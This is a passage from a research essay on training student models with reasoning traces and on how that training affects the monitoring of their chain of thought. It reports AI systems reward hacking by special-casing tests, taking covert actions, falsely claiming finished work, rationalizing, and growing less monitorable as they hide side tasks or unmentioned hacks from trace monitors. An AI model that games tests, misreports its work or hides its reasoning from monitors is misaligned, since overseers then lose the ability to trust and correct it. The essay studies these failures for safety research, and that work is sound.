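A student does not automatically learn to omit influences on its answers just because its teacher does. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* gives an example in which a model is asked whether one can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that mercury has a high viscosity and that the coin would probably sink, and answered no. When the prompt said that a professor favoured yes, the model wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity and would carry the coin along, without mentioning the professor. The hinted answer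 is right because most coins float on mercury, so a filter for correct answers would keep this trace.

If a developer removes the professor from the question and trains a student on the rest, the student may learn a poor explanation, such as that the flowing mercury would carry the coin, and its answer may depend on that explanation. When it later gives this explanation, it isn't hiding a professor's influence, because its prompt doesn't mention one. If the developer leaves the professor in the question, the student sees an influence and a trace that ignores it, and many such examples could teach it not to mention what influences its answers.

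Answer-conditioned traces fall somewhere in between. The writer saw the answer and was often told not to mention it, but the student sees neither the answer nor the instructions, so its training data contains no visible example of concealment. The data also contains few traces that state where an idea came from, which may make the student less likely to state this in its own reasoning. This effect is plausible, but it is an inference.

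Training can affect disclosure even if it involves no hints. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics without hints, once with ordinary reinforcement learning and once with a variant designed to make traces more faithful. When later given wrong hints, both models followed them about equally often, but the paper reports that the variant's gain in faithfulness carried over to how the model's traces reflected the hints. The study used reinforcement learning, not distillation, but it shows that training on ordinary problems could change a student's disclosure as a side effect, so substitute traces without hints may still affect it.

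## Influences on the teacher that the trace omits

Besides an answer in the prompt, other influences can shape a teacher's trace and be missing from the student's training example. These include a safety policy, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that encouraged cheating, or a disposition left over from earlier training. If c is such an influence, the teacher produces its trace z and answer y from p(z, y | c, x), but the developer stores only x, z and y. Training then teaches the student to respond to x alone as the teacher responded under c. Researchers call this context distillation.

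A policy or disposition is easier to pass on to a student than a correct answer, because it stays the same across thousands of examples and the student can store its effects in its parameters. The correct answer changes with every question, so the student can't carry it over to a new one.

### A policy removed on purpose

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method for the company's o-series reasoning models that depends on this kind of omission:

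1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety policy into the system prompt and have the model write a trace and an answer.
3. Filter the results with a second model that also has the policy.
4. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples.
5. Apply reinforcement learning, with the second model supplying the reward.

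The traces refer to the policy, so the model learns both what the policy says and how to apply it. In one sample, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher for a payment method that the police can't track. In its trace, the model decodes the message, refers to the policy and concludes that the user wants help breaking the law. Its visible answer is a one-sentence refusal.

Because that sentence gives no reason, a trace reconstructed from it might teach a student to refuse encoded messages in general, though this is an inference rather than a finding.

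OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted manipulation better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in much more than the deleted policy, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the deletion.

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a later use of the method, in which OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research taught models a short set of rules against covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to a task. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. On conversations resembling ordinary use, a separate measure of deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. The trained models also recognised more often in their traces that they were being tested. When the researchers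 removed these remarks, covert actions increased, so part of the improvement may not extend beyond tests.

Developers can also take the traces from a different teacher. For *STAR-1* (2025), GPT-4o sorted requests into safety categories, and DeepSeek-R1 was then given the policy for each request's category and wrote a trace and an answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also trained students on a stronger model's policy-based traces, and attributed the students' remaining unsafe behaviour to their base models. A student can learn from the traces to consult a policy and still keep what it had learned before.

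### Honest answers written under a prompt to cheat

The same procedure can pass on a bad influence even when every answer is good. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems to solve. Each problem had several test cases, one of them wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by cheating, which meant writing code that treated that test's input as a special case. When a system prompt told it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, it cheated 28 percent of the time.

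They sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones and filtered out any remaining cheats. They then removed by hand two or three cheats that the automatic judge had missed, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these without the system prompt and tested it on new problems of the same kind. It cheated significantly more often than before training. When they left the system prompt in the training examples, the same responses made the model cheat less.

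The traces are probably the cause. The model mentioned the test cases in half of them, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32 percent, and noted that a test was wrong in 20 percent. In one problem, the task was to return the largest of three numbers, but the test expected 10 even though one of the numbers was 30. The model wrote that it would "enforce the return of the first argument in specific cases", but its code correctly returned the largest number. A filter that checks only the code accepts this example, and training on it teaches the student to think about satisfying a wrong test without being asked.

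The data also affected other models. GPT-4o cheated more after training on it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less after training, but still more than when they were trained with the system prompt left in. This suggests much of the effect comes from readable content and not from some signal that only GPT-4o-mini can pick up.

The experiment used only one kind of programming task and very little data, and nobody trained a student on the code alone, which would show whether the traces were responsible. In the discussion below *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the researchers agreed that this test would be valuable. They also reported that the honest examples produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheats alone. A commenter objected that the ordinary training had kept the system prompt, which may have taught the model to cheat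 mainly when told to. The researchers don't believe this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

Swapping the two prompts has the opposite effect. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* generates responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and trains on them under one that permits it. Among other things, this kept models from learning to special-case incorrect tests. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses a related method, training on examples of the bad behaviour with a prompt that asks for it. The trained model rarely shows the behaviour by default, but a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brings it back.

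A trace can also reduce what a student picks up. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on responses by Qwen3-32B with an inoculation prompt, then measured the rate of misaligned behaviour under the same prompt. The rate was 18.4 percent when Qwen wrote the responses without reasoning, 6.3 percent when it reasoned first but the researchers deleted the traces, and 3.1 percent when they kept the traces. The paper suggests that the traces extend the prompt. But most of the drop occurred even with the traces deleted, so the responses themselves must have differed.

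In all these experiments, what the student learns from a response depends on the prompt stored with it. A developer who trains on conversations that other people collected may not know what instructions the teacher had.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In the cheating experiment, a careful reader could find signs of the missing prompt. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a trait can pass to a student even without such signs, and called this subliminal learning. In the basic set-up, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher told in its prompt that it is obsessed with cats continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The data never mentions cats, but a student trained on it may name the cat as its favourite animal. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues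 also found that students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning traces.

A simplified version of the theory behind this assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters θ, and that the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with step size η and squared error as the loss, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

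Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever the text is about. Training on lists of numbers can therefore move the student's parameters towards the teacher's, including those responsible for the trait. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is also different, and the overlap may be negative.

Askin and colleagues measured the effect with text closer to a reasoning trace. They made four teachers by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give harmful advice or critiques about medicine or sports. The teachers then solved 7,500 mathematics problems, and another model removed any solution that scored 60 or less out of 100 for alignment or coherence. The students started from the original Llama model and trained only on the remaining text. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned responses, averaged over the four teachers:

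| Model | Misaligned responses, % |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 6.7 |
| Teachers | 83.3 |
| Students trained on filtered mathematics solutions | 25.6 |
| Students trained on filtered answers to general requests | 57.6 |

General answers passed on much more than mathematics did, although there were at most 1,200 of them. The filter did not check whether the mathematics was correct, so the result doesn't directly show what correct solutions pass on. The comparison also lacks students trained on an unaltered model's solutions, and fine-tuning alone may have weakened the tested students' safety training. But aligned teachers reduced misalignment in already misaligned students with every data source that Askin and colleagues tried, which suggests that the teacher matters.

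All these students shared a starting model with their teachers. A company that trains its own model on Claude's or GPT's answers starts from a different model than the teacher's, and the evidence for subliminal transfer between different models is much weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen models through lists of numbers and found no transfer in either direction. Qwen students of a dog-loving OLMo teacher chose dogs 5.2 percent of the time, down from 10.1 percent before training. According to the paper, the teacher's prompt acts like a fixed vector added to its internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector. Different models represent the same concept by different vectors, which may be why the preferences did not transfer.

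In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo showed that subliminal learning does not strictly require the teacher and student to share a starting model. They trained many small students on lists of numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted the runs in which a student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did, which would rarely happen by chance.

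| Teacher and student | Runs above every control, % | Median gain in those runs, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37 | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

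The medians leave out failed runs, so the typical effect between different models was even smaller. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. With on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own text, a preference transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. However, an outsider who receives only text can't use that method.

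Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model. This is evidence against the claim in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the whole model.

Experiments with lists of numbers may underestimate how much prose can transmit. Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which filtered natural-language text carried preferences from one model family to another. Prose has more room for choices of emphasis and example that a filter misses but any model can learn from. The effect also varies by trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal transfer in eight further tasks using a single Qwen model, but in the summarisation task a preference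 for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

The model that writes a substitute trace may matter more than the hidden teacher. One of Zhang and colleagues' students started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as did the model that wrote its traces, but the hidden teacher had a different starting model. If subliminal transfer occurs in such a pipeline, the student is more likely to acquire the trace writer's dispositions than the teacher's, though nobody seems to have tested this.

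### What a filter for correct answers removes

Filtering by outcome is worthwhile because it removes direct examples of bad behaviour. Lu Wang and co-workers (2026) found, using a test environment called Countdown-Code, that models can learn to cheat during supervised training even if only a small fraction of the examples contain cheating.

What such a filter does to a feature of the traces depends on how often that feature goes with a bad outcome. Suppose a share q of the traces has the feature, h₁ is the rate of bad outcomes among those traces, and h is the rate among all traces. After filtering, the share with the feature is

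q(1 − h₁) / (1 − h)

Suppose that when a model is prompted to cheat, 60 percent of its traces discuss the tests, and that 40 percent of these end in a cheat, compared with 10 percent of the others. The overall cheating rate is then 28 percent, as in the programming experiment. Removing every trace that ends in a cheat lowers the share that discuss the tests only from 60 to 50 percent. If the model would discuss the tests in 20 percent of its traces without the prompt, the student is still trained on this habit two and a half times as often as it would be on traces generated without the prompt.

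The filter makes any feature that correlates with good outcomes more common. Suppose 10 percent of traces rely on a leaked answer and are always right, while half of the others are wrong. After filtering, 18 percent of the remaining traces rely on the leaked answer. The earlier finding that DeepSeek-R1 rarely acknowledges helpful hints suggests that few of those traces would show this reliance.

The filter also keeps faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on valid traces for artificial mathematics problems whose steps a program could check. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of the models' correct answers came with invalid traces. A developer who trained on those answers would need to check the steps as well.

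Checking the steps would not stop subliminal transfer, because the signal doesn't depend on any step being wrong. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the signal is mostly in a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different choices. In a mathematics solution, such a choice might be between two equally correct phrasings. Starting the student from a different model than the teacher's protects against this better than a stricter filter does, although Tang and colleagues' results show that the protection is incomplete.

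## Effects on monitoring a student's reasoning

A developer can't filter every unwanted influence out of a student's training data, so it may have to catch the effects later by reading what the student writes. It can monitor its model's reasoning better than users of a commercial teacher can, because it owns the student and sees every trace in full. How much it can learn from the traces depends partly on the text the student trained on.

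A monitor, usually another language model, searches each reasoning trace for signs of trouble and triggers an automatic safeguard or a human review if it finds any. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as things to look for. According to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI already monitors the traces of its frontier models and internal agents for reward hacking, among other things. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

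### How researchers score monitorability

A trace doesn't need to record every step to be monitorable. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model skips 2 × 2 = 4 in the middle of a long multiplication, and a monitor can still follow the reasoning if it can fill in that fact.

To score a monitor, researchers need to know what the model really did. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, use three kinds of test:

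- Intervention evaluations change the prompt, for example by adding a hint or a patient's own guess at a diagnosis. The monitor has to tell from the trace whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process evaluations use problems with few known routes to the answer. One asks for the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres in its lifetime, and experts listed three sets of physical principles that lead to the result. A model that answers correctly almost certainly used one of them, so the monitor should find it in the trace.
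- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks whose result reveals the behaviour. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated. The monitor has to recognise this from the trace.

Some answer-conditioned traces would fail a process evaluation. The trace for the jacket problem would fail because it starts from the answer, 100 dollars, instead of deriving it.

The score for all three is called g-mean², the product of two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. Take a student that cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs. The monitor flags 80 of those, along with 45 of the 900 honest runs. Its detection rate is 0.80 and its false-alarm rate is 0.05, so

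g-mean² = TPR × TNR = 0.80 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.76

Suppose a second student cheats just as often but mentions it less, and the monitor flags only 50 of its 100 cheating runs. With the same false-alarm rate, the score drops to 0.475. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25.

Guan and colleagues chose this score because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. If the first student cheated in only 10 of 1,000 runs, an equally good monitor would flag 8 of them and about 50 honest runs. F1, which Zhang and colleagues used to measure word overlap, would fall from 0.71 to 0.24, while g-mean² would stay at 0.76. Students trained on different traces may well cheat at different rates, so the score used to compare them should not depend on that rate. However, 50 of the 58 alarms in this example would be false, which matters to a developer who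 has to check each one by hand.

Intervention evaluations need a correction for hinted answers that the model would have chosen anyway, and they use the same lower bound as Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis experiment. If the model picks option B in 25 percent of runs without the hint and 85 percent with it, the hint accounts for at least 71 percent of the B answers in the hinted runs. The corrected detection rate is the share of all B answers in the hinted runs that the monitor flags, divided by 0.71 and capped at 1. A monitor that flags half of them has a corrected rate of 0.71. The final score multiplies this rate by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for runs without the hint and one for runs in which the model saw the hint and didn't choose B. If these are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is 0.71 × √(0.95 × 0.90), or about 0.65.

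On these tests, most of the models that Guan and colleagues tried were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Nobody seems to have used the tests to compare otherwise identical students trained on native traces and on substitutes. Substitutes might lower the scores by leading the student to write tidy text that omits its doubts and discarded plans, to do more of its work outside the trace, or to treat the trace as something written for a reader.

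### Tidy text

A discarded plan can be the most useful part of a trace for a monitor. In one of the impossible coding tasks, the model wrote that it could try a trick, then conceded that the trick was "arguably cheating". In another run, the model cheated without writing anything suspicious and told the user that it had implemented the fix. Someone who reconstructs the reasoning from that answer has no admission to work from. The same would be true of the first run if its answer also didn't mention the trick. In both cases, the student would train on a trace that describes an ordinary fix.

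The transfer of style has been measured, but the resulting loss of information to a monitor is an inference. Aneesh and colleagues' chemistry student model, for example, largely stopped using backtracking phrases. A student that no longer writes "wait" while predicting reactions might still say, in a coding task, that it is about to special-case a test. Phrase counts can't settle this, because a trace without hesitation can still contain an openly stated plan.

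The evidence on trace length is also inconclusive. Guan and colleagues found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor, which suggests that a student trained on concise explanations would be harder to oversee. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found the opposite when they changed the length limit during reinforcement learning. Their 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 reached an average g-mean² of 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. They suspect that the higher limits encouraged diffuse and repetitive reasoning. Guan and colleagues let trained models think for longer, whereas Xiong and colleagues changed the training itself. Together, the results suggest that a short trace is a problem only if the missing text was informative, which it sometimes is. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) includes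 compression among the kinds of training that had made its test models harder to monitor, though further training largely reversed the effect.

A substitute could also make a student easier to monitor. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on unfamiliar reasoning tasks made the language of traces drift into unusual, seemingly nonsensical text. Koller also proves that this kind of training permits unlimited drift and that supervised fine-tuning does not. A strong teacher trained this way may write native traces that a monitor struggles to read. Training a student on reconstructions in ordinary English, instead of on those traces, would keep it from learning the odd language. The student's reasoning might then be more readable but lack the teacher's second thoughts, and only a direct test could show which change affects the score more.

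### Work outside the trace

A monitor that reads only the trace can't see reasoning that the model doesn't write down. The main measured causes of a model's ability to reason without a trace are unrelated to distillation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability is stronger when the base model has lower perplexity (it predicts text more accurately), and that some architectural changes also help. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) compiled further evidence for the link with perplexity. OpenAI's summary links model-generated training data to the ability to control what the trace contains, not to the ability to reason outside it.

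Substitute traces may train a student to leave steps out of its written reasoning, because the training loss rewards it for predicting the answer even when the trace omits those steps. Suppose a summary of how to calculate 17 × 24 reads "I split the second number, multiplied each part and added the results", followed by the answer 408. To assign a high probability to 408, the student has to get there without seeing the partial products 340 and 68. Training on a native trace that contains them would give it practice in writing them down. A trace that states the answer in its first line similarly trains the student to answer before writing any steps.

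But a student may not learn to carry out the missing steps internally, and small students apparently don't. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, became much worse at mathematics after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. A larger student might succeed more often, which would fit the *SCOTT* result that larger students relied less on their explanations. Long reconstructions that include each step should instead train the student to rely on the written reasoning, because using it lowers the student's loss.

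Misbehaviour doesn't always take much reasoning. The clearest monitoring misses in Guan and colleagues' study came from tasks in which tools were broken or essential information was missing, and the model falsely reported that it had done the work. Such a lie requires no calculation, so the argument that hard tasks force reasoning into the trace doesn't apply. Detection then depends on whether the model tends to mention what it is doing.

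Harder questions may not make reasoning easier to monitor if the hint is easy to use. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder test questions, for example on larger logic puzzles than on small ones. They suggest that a model that can't derive an answer may rely on the hint without explaining how. This fits METR's and Dhoot's findings that difficulty in using the hint made the reasoning visible. A further inference is that poor substitute traces could make a student harder to monitor without giving it any new ability to reason silently, because a student with weak derivations would need hints more often.

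### Traces composed for a reader

A substitute trace is often composed to present a solution, whereas a model writes a native trace while working the problem out. The substitute's writer may have been told to use the first person, keep to a few steps and avoid mentioning the answer. A student trained on such text might learn to decide what its trace shows separately from how it solves the problem.

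A related ability is controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, describes a test of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid a certain word. The controllability score, which is the share of traces that comply, ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percent across the models. Models often wrote in their traces that they were failing to follow the instruction, then continued to fail. OpenAI took this as good news because a model that can't avoid a word in its reasoning when told to may also be unable to hide a harmful plan.

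The upper end of that range is out of date. In October, Cheng (2026) reported in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released before the test existed, had stronger control than any current model. OpenAI's models had also improved quickly, from 2.6 percent for GPT-5 to 6.0 percent for GPT-5.1 and 15.4 percent for GPT-5.2.

Very little training can make models better at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. In a METR research note, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh (2026) had four open models solve problems normally, then added an instruction to each prompt and edited the trace to fit it, for example by translating it, deleting its commas or putting it in capitals. After training on 240 such examples, the models' average compliance on a separate set of tests rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent. Some instructions in the two sets were similar, but leaving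 out the closest match reduced the average gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh did not show that the models became harder to monitor, and they doubt that leading companies would train for this ability directly.

Their edited traces resemble substitutes in that someone changed the text after the reasoning was finished, but the prompts are different. Their student's training data included both the instruction and a trace that obeyed it, so the student could learn to follow such requests in its reasoning. In most of the pipelines described earlier, only the trace writer receives the instructions. A student trained that way can learn a fixed style, but its data contains no examples of changing style on request.

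#### The lifecycle study

OpenAI's November 2026 lifecycle study comes closest to testing the effect of distilled data. It examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two stand-ins for monitorability, namely the ability to reason without a trace and controllability. Model-generated data could increase controllability. As Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, describe the experiment, the data were traces from a more controllable teacher, and students that trained on them became more controllable themselves. (Yong worked on both studies.)

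So the finding concerns a trait that passes from teacher to student through the teacher's traces, and it does not compare native traces with substitutes. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the size of the increase. OpenAI warns that both stand-ins are imperfect, but concludes that together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The effect of substitute traces on a student's controllability depends on whether the model that writes them counts as a controllable teacher. An ordinary model reconstructs another model's reasoning as visible output, and models follow instructions about their output far more reliably than instructions about their own reasoning. The student then learns to produce this highly controlled text where it reasons, which could raise its controllability more than native traces would. The student could instead copy only the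 wording and be no better able to vary its reasoning than before.

#### From controllability to monitorability

A model that can control its trace doesn't necessarily use that control to leave things out. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (October 2026) called it an open question whether higher controllability goes with lower monitorability. Yong and colleagues partly answered that question the next month.

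The training data came from 15,000 mathematics problems that the open model gpt-oss-20b had solved correctly. GPT-5.5 rewrote each reasoning trace in the voice of a character named in the prompt and kept the original answer. The data contained nothing about monitors or misbehaviour. After training on it, the model received tasks that each came with a second, covert task, such as a small coding job alongside a mathematics problem. A monitor read the trace and judged whether the model was pursuing the covert task.

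Without any instruction to conceal its reasoning, the trained model scored an average g-mean² of 0.68, compared with 0.94 for the original model. Yong and colleagues had set the monitor to raise false alarms in about 5 percent of ordinary runs. If the actual rate stayed near that, the monitor detected about 99 percent of the original model's successful covert tasks and about 72 percent of the trained model's. Shorter traces don't explain the whole drop, because the gap remained when Yong and colleagues compared traces of similar length. The trained model often completed the second task without mentioning it.

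This is the most direct evidence that training on rewritten traces can make a model harder to monitor, even when the rewriting looks harmless and every answer is correct. It applies only partly to distillation from a hidden teacher, because GPT-5.5 rewrote the model's own traces and didn't have to invent the reasoning. The prompts also named the character, so the model was practising control over its trace, as in the METR experiment. The drop from 0.94 to 0.68 therefore combines the effects of imitating another writer's text and learning to follow instructions about the trace. A student trained on reconstructions without such instructions might show a smaller drop.

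The score also fell less when the covert task took more reasoning. The trained model's score was 0.16 below the original model's on physics questions it could answer without a trace, and 0.07 below on those that required one. When Yong and colleagues trained the larger Kimi-K2.6 in the same way and tested it as an agent, its score approached 1.0 on long tasks. Such training would therefore weaken monitoring most for quick, simple misbehaviour.

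#### A habit of persuasion

*Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) describes an experiment with traces that argue for a choice the model already favours. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. Students trained on its traces and answers also learned to rationalise, including when a rule required them to take the guaranteed option. This happened even when all the training dilemmas allowed either option, so that no example broke a rule. Koghuashvili found the same transfer to Gemma 4 12B and a distilled Llama model.

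Supervised training on one model's rationalizations produced another model that rationalizes, which directly answers part of the question about habits. But these traces came from the teacher itself, which was defending its own preference. A substitute writer defends the answer it was given, which is usually correct, and the student may learn only to write good arguments. A monitor could read a coherent argument for the student's choice and mistake it for the real reason. If the monitor knows a rule, it can at least check whether the student broke it, but an unstated preference between two permitted options would be harder to notice.

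### What later reinforcement learning changes

Most students go on to reinforcement learning, which can change their traces again. Published results seem to disagree about whether it raises or lowers controllability. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that controllability declined with further post-training. It fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning in OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open 7-billion-parameter model. In November OpenAI's lifecycle study found that reinforcement learning can raise controllability.

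Both findings can be true. As its name indicates, the OLMo model trained on mathematics and started reinforcement learning without a warm start, so its results provide little evidence about students that begin with distilled traces or train on other tasks. Rewarding correct mathematical answers does not train a model to follow instructions about its reasoning, whereas rewards on a broader mixture of tasks might. The November finding shows that the decline does not always occur.

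Xiong and colleagues studied models closer to distilled students, and they measured monitorability itself. Qwen3-4B and the 1.5B distilled version of R1 had both already had a warm start on long traces. During reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on correct answers and format. The table shows the gains in g-mean², averaged over both models and several kinds of test question:

| Training tasks | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
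| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| All | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The first column shows the best result from a series of checkpoints, so chance variation makes it somewhat too high. Even so, most of the improvement came early, and its size depended on the tasks. On some tests, training Qwen3-4B on science made it harder to monitor. Task scores and monitorability scores sometimes moved in opposite directions.

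Among the single subjects, instruction-following tasks helped most. When Xiong and colleagues added 600 steps of these tasks after 600 steps of other training, the best scores reached 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the R1 student, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 without them. In the work on controllability, by contrast, training models to follow instructions preceded a loss of monitorability, possibly because those instructions concerned the trace.

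It is less clear whether the students' answers came to depend more on their reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found that higher monitorability correlated with more attention to the prompt and less attention from the answer to the trace. A model may therefore mention a hint more often because it attends more to the prompt, while its trace remains a rationalization. They call this risk a "false sense of monitorability". To check for it, they altered the conclusion at the end of a trace and observed whether the answer changed. The results largely agreed with the monitorability scores for Qwen3-4B, but for the R1 student the agreement varied by subject.

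The difficulty of the training problems made a large difference. Xiong and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how often the R1 student solved them in 16 attempts. Training on problems it usually solved gave an average g-mean² of 0.39, compared with 0.21 for problems it solved at most half the time. On mathematics tests, the scores were 0.45 and 0.06. The researchers suspect that rare successes gave the model too little reward to settle into consistent reasoning. This could also affect students with a poor warm start.

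A problem's difficulty depends on the student. If substitute traces leave a student with a lower success rate than native traces would, the same problem set is harder for that student, and training on it might improve monitorability less. Koller's result suggests a similar risk, since language drift appeared when the rewarded behaviour could not be elicited from the starting model. Differences in accuracy between native and substitute warm starts often shrink after reinforcement learning, but differences in monitorability may not. For example, the maze model trained on swapped traces became more accurate but still wrote no valid traces.

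Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce the monitorability of OpenAI's frontier models. One test, for deliberate underperformance, showed an apparent drop late in a training run, which they traced to sampling noise in April 2026. At that stage of training, the model rarely underperformed on purpose, so random mistakes looked like deliberate underperformance, and the monitor found no evidence of it in the trace. With a stricter filter, there were too few valid cases to report from about step 600 onwards. A comparison of students could go wrong in the same way if one of them rarely shows the behaviour being tested.

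### Pressure on written reasoning

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, analyses a small training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

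If the solution features fairly measure how often the model hacked, hacks rose from 100 at the start to 126 at the end, and those the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who looked only at the reasoning's vocabulary would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate, which supports Google's view that pressure on the trace made the model mention them less often.

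Supervised distillation doesn't reward the student for hacking or punish it for admitting that it hacked, so Google's figures can't be used to predict the effects of substitute traces. But a developer who removes suspicious sentences from training traces, or has a writer replace them with clean explanations, also makes admissions rarer without necessarily making the behaviour rarer. Google's run shows that a behaviour and the model's written admissions of it can move in opposite directions, so counting suspicious words is a bad test of whether a cleaned dataset has produced a well-behaved student.

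Even direct pressure on a model's reasoning doesn't inevitably make that reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

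### The general trend

Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, whatever their developers do about distillation. In December 2026, AISI reported that the unreleased models it tested solved more hard problems without visible reasoning and were better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

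These observations are of finished models that differ in size, architecture, pretraining and later training all at once, so they don't identify distillation as a cause. Better base models would produce part of the trend without it. Comparing a new student with an old one has the same problem. If the new student started from a stronger base model, it may be harder to monitor for that reason alone. Isolating the effect of the traces requires comparing students that have the same base model but were trained on different traces.

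## Testing and repairing trace data and students

A developer can run that comparison on a small scale, but it still requires training both students. Checking the traces first is cheaper and can keep a bad dataset out of training.

### Recording how each trace came about

The developer has to record what the writer of each trace could see while generating the traces, because neither the text nor a filter for correct answers is a reliable way to find out later. The record should include the model that wrote the trace, the exact prompt, any information the model was given, such as a summary, the final answer or a full solution, and any later edits and filters. Robert and Qader suggest ranking extra information by how far it presupposes the solution, which would make a worked solution riskier than feedback on a mistake.

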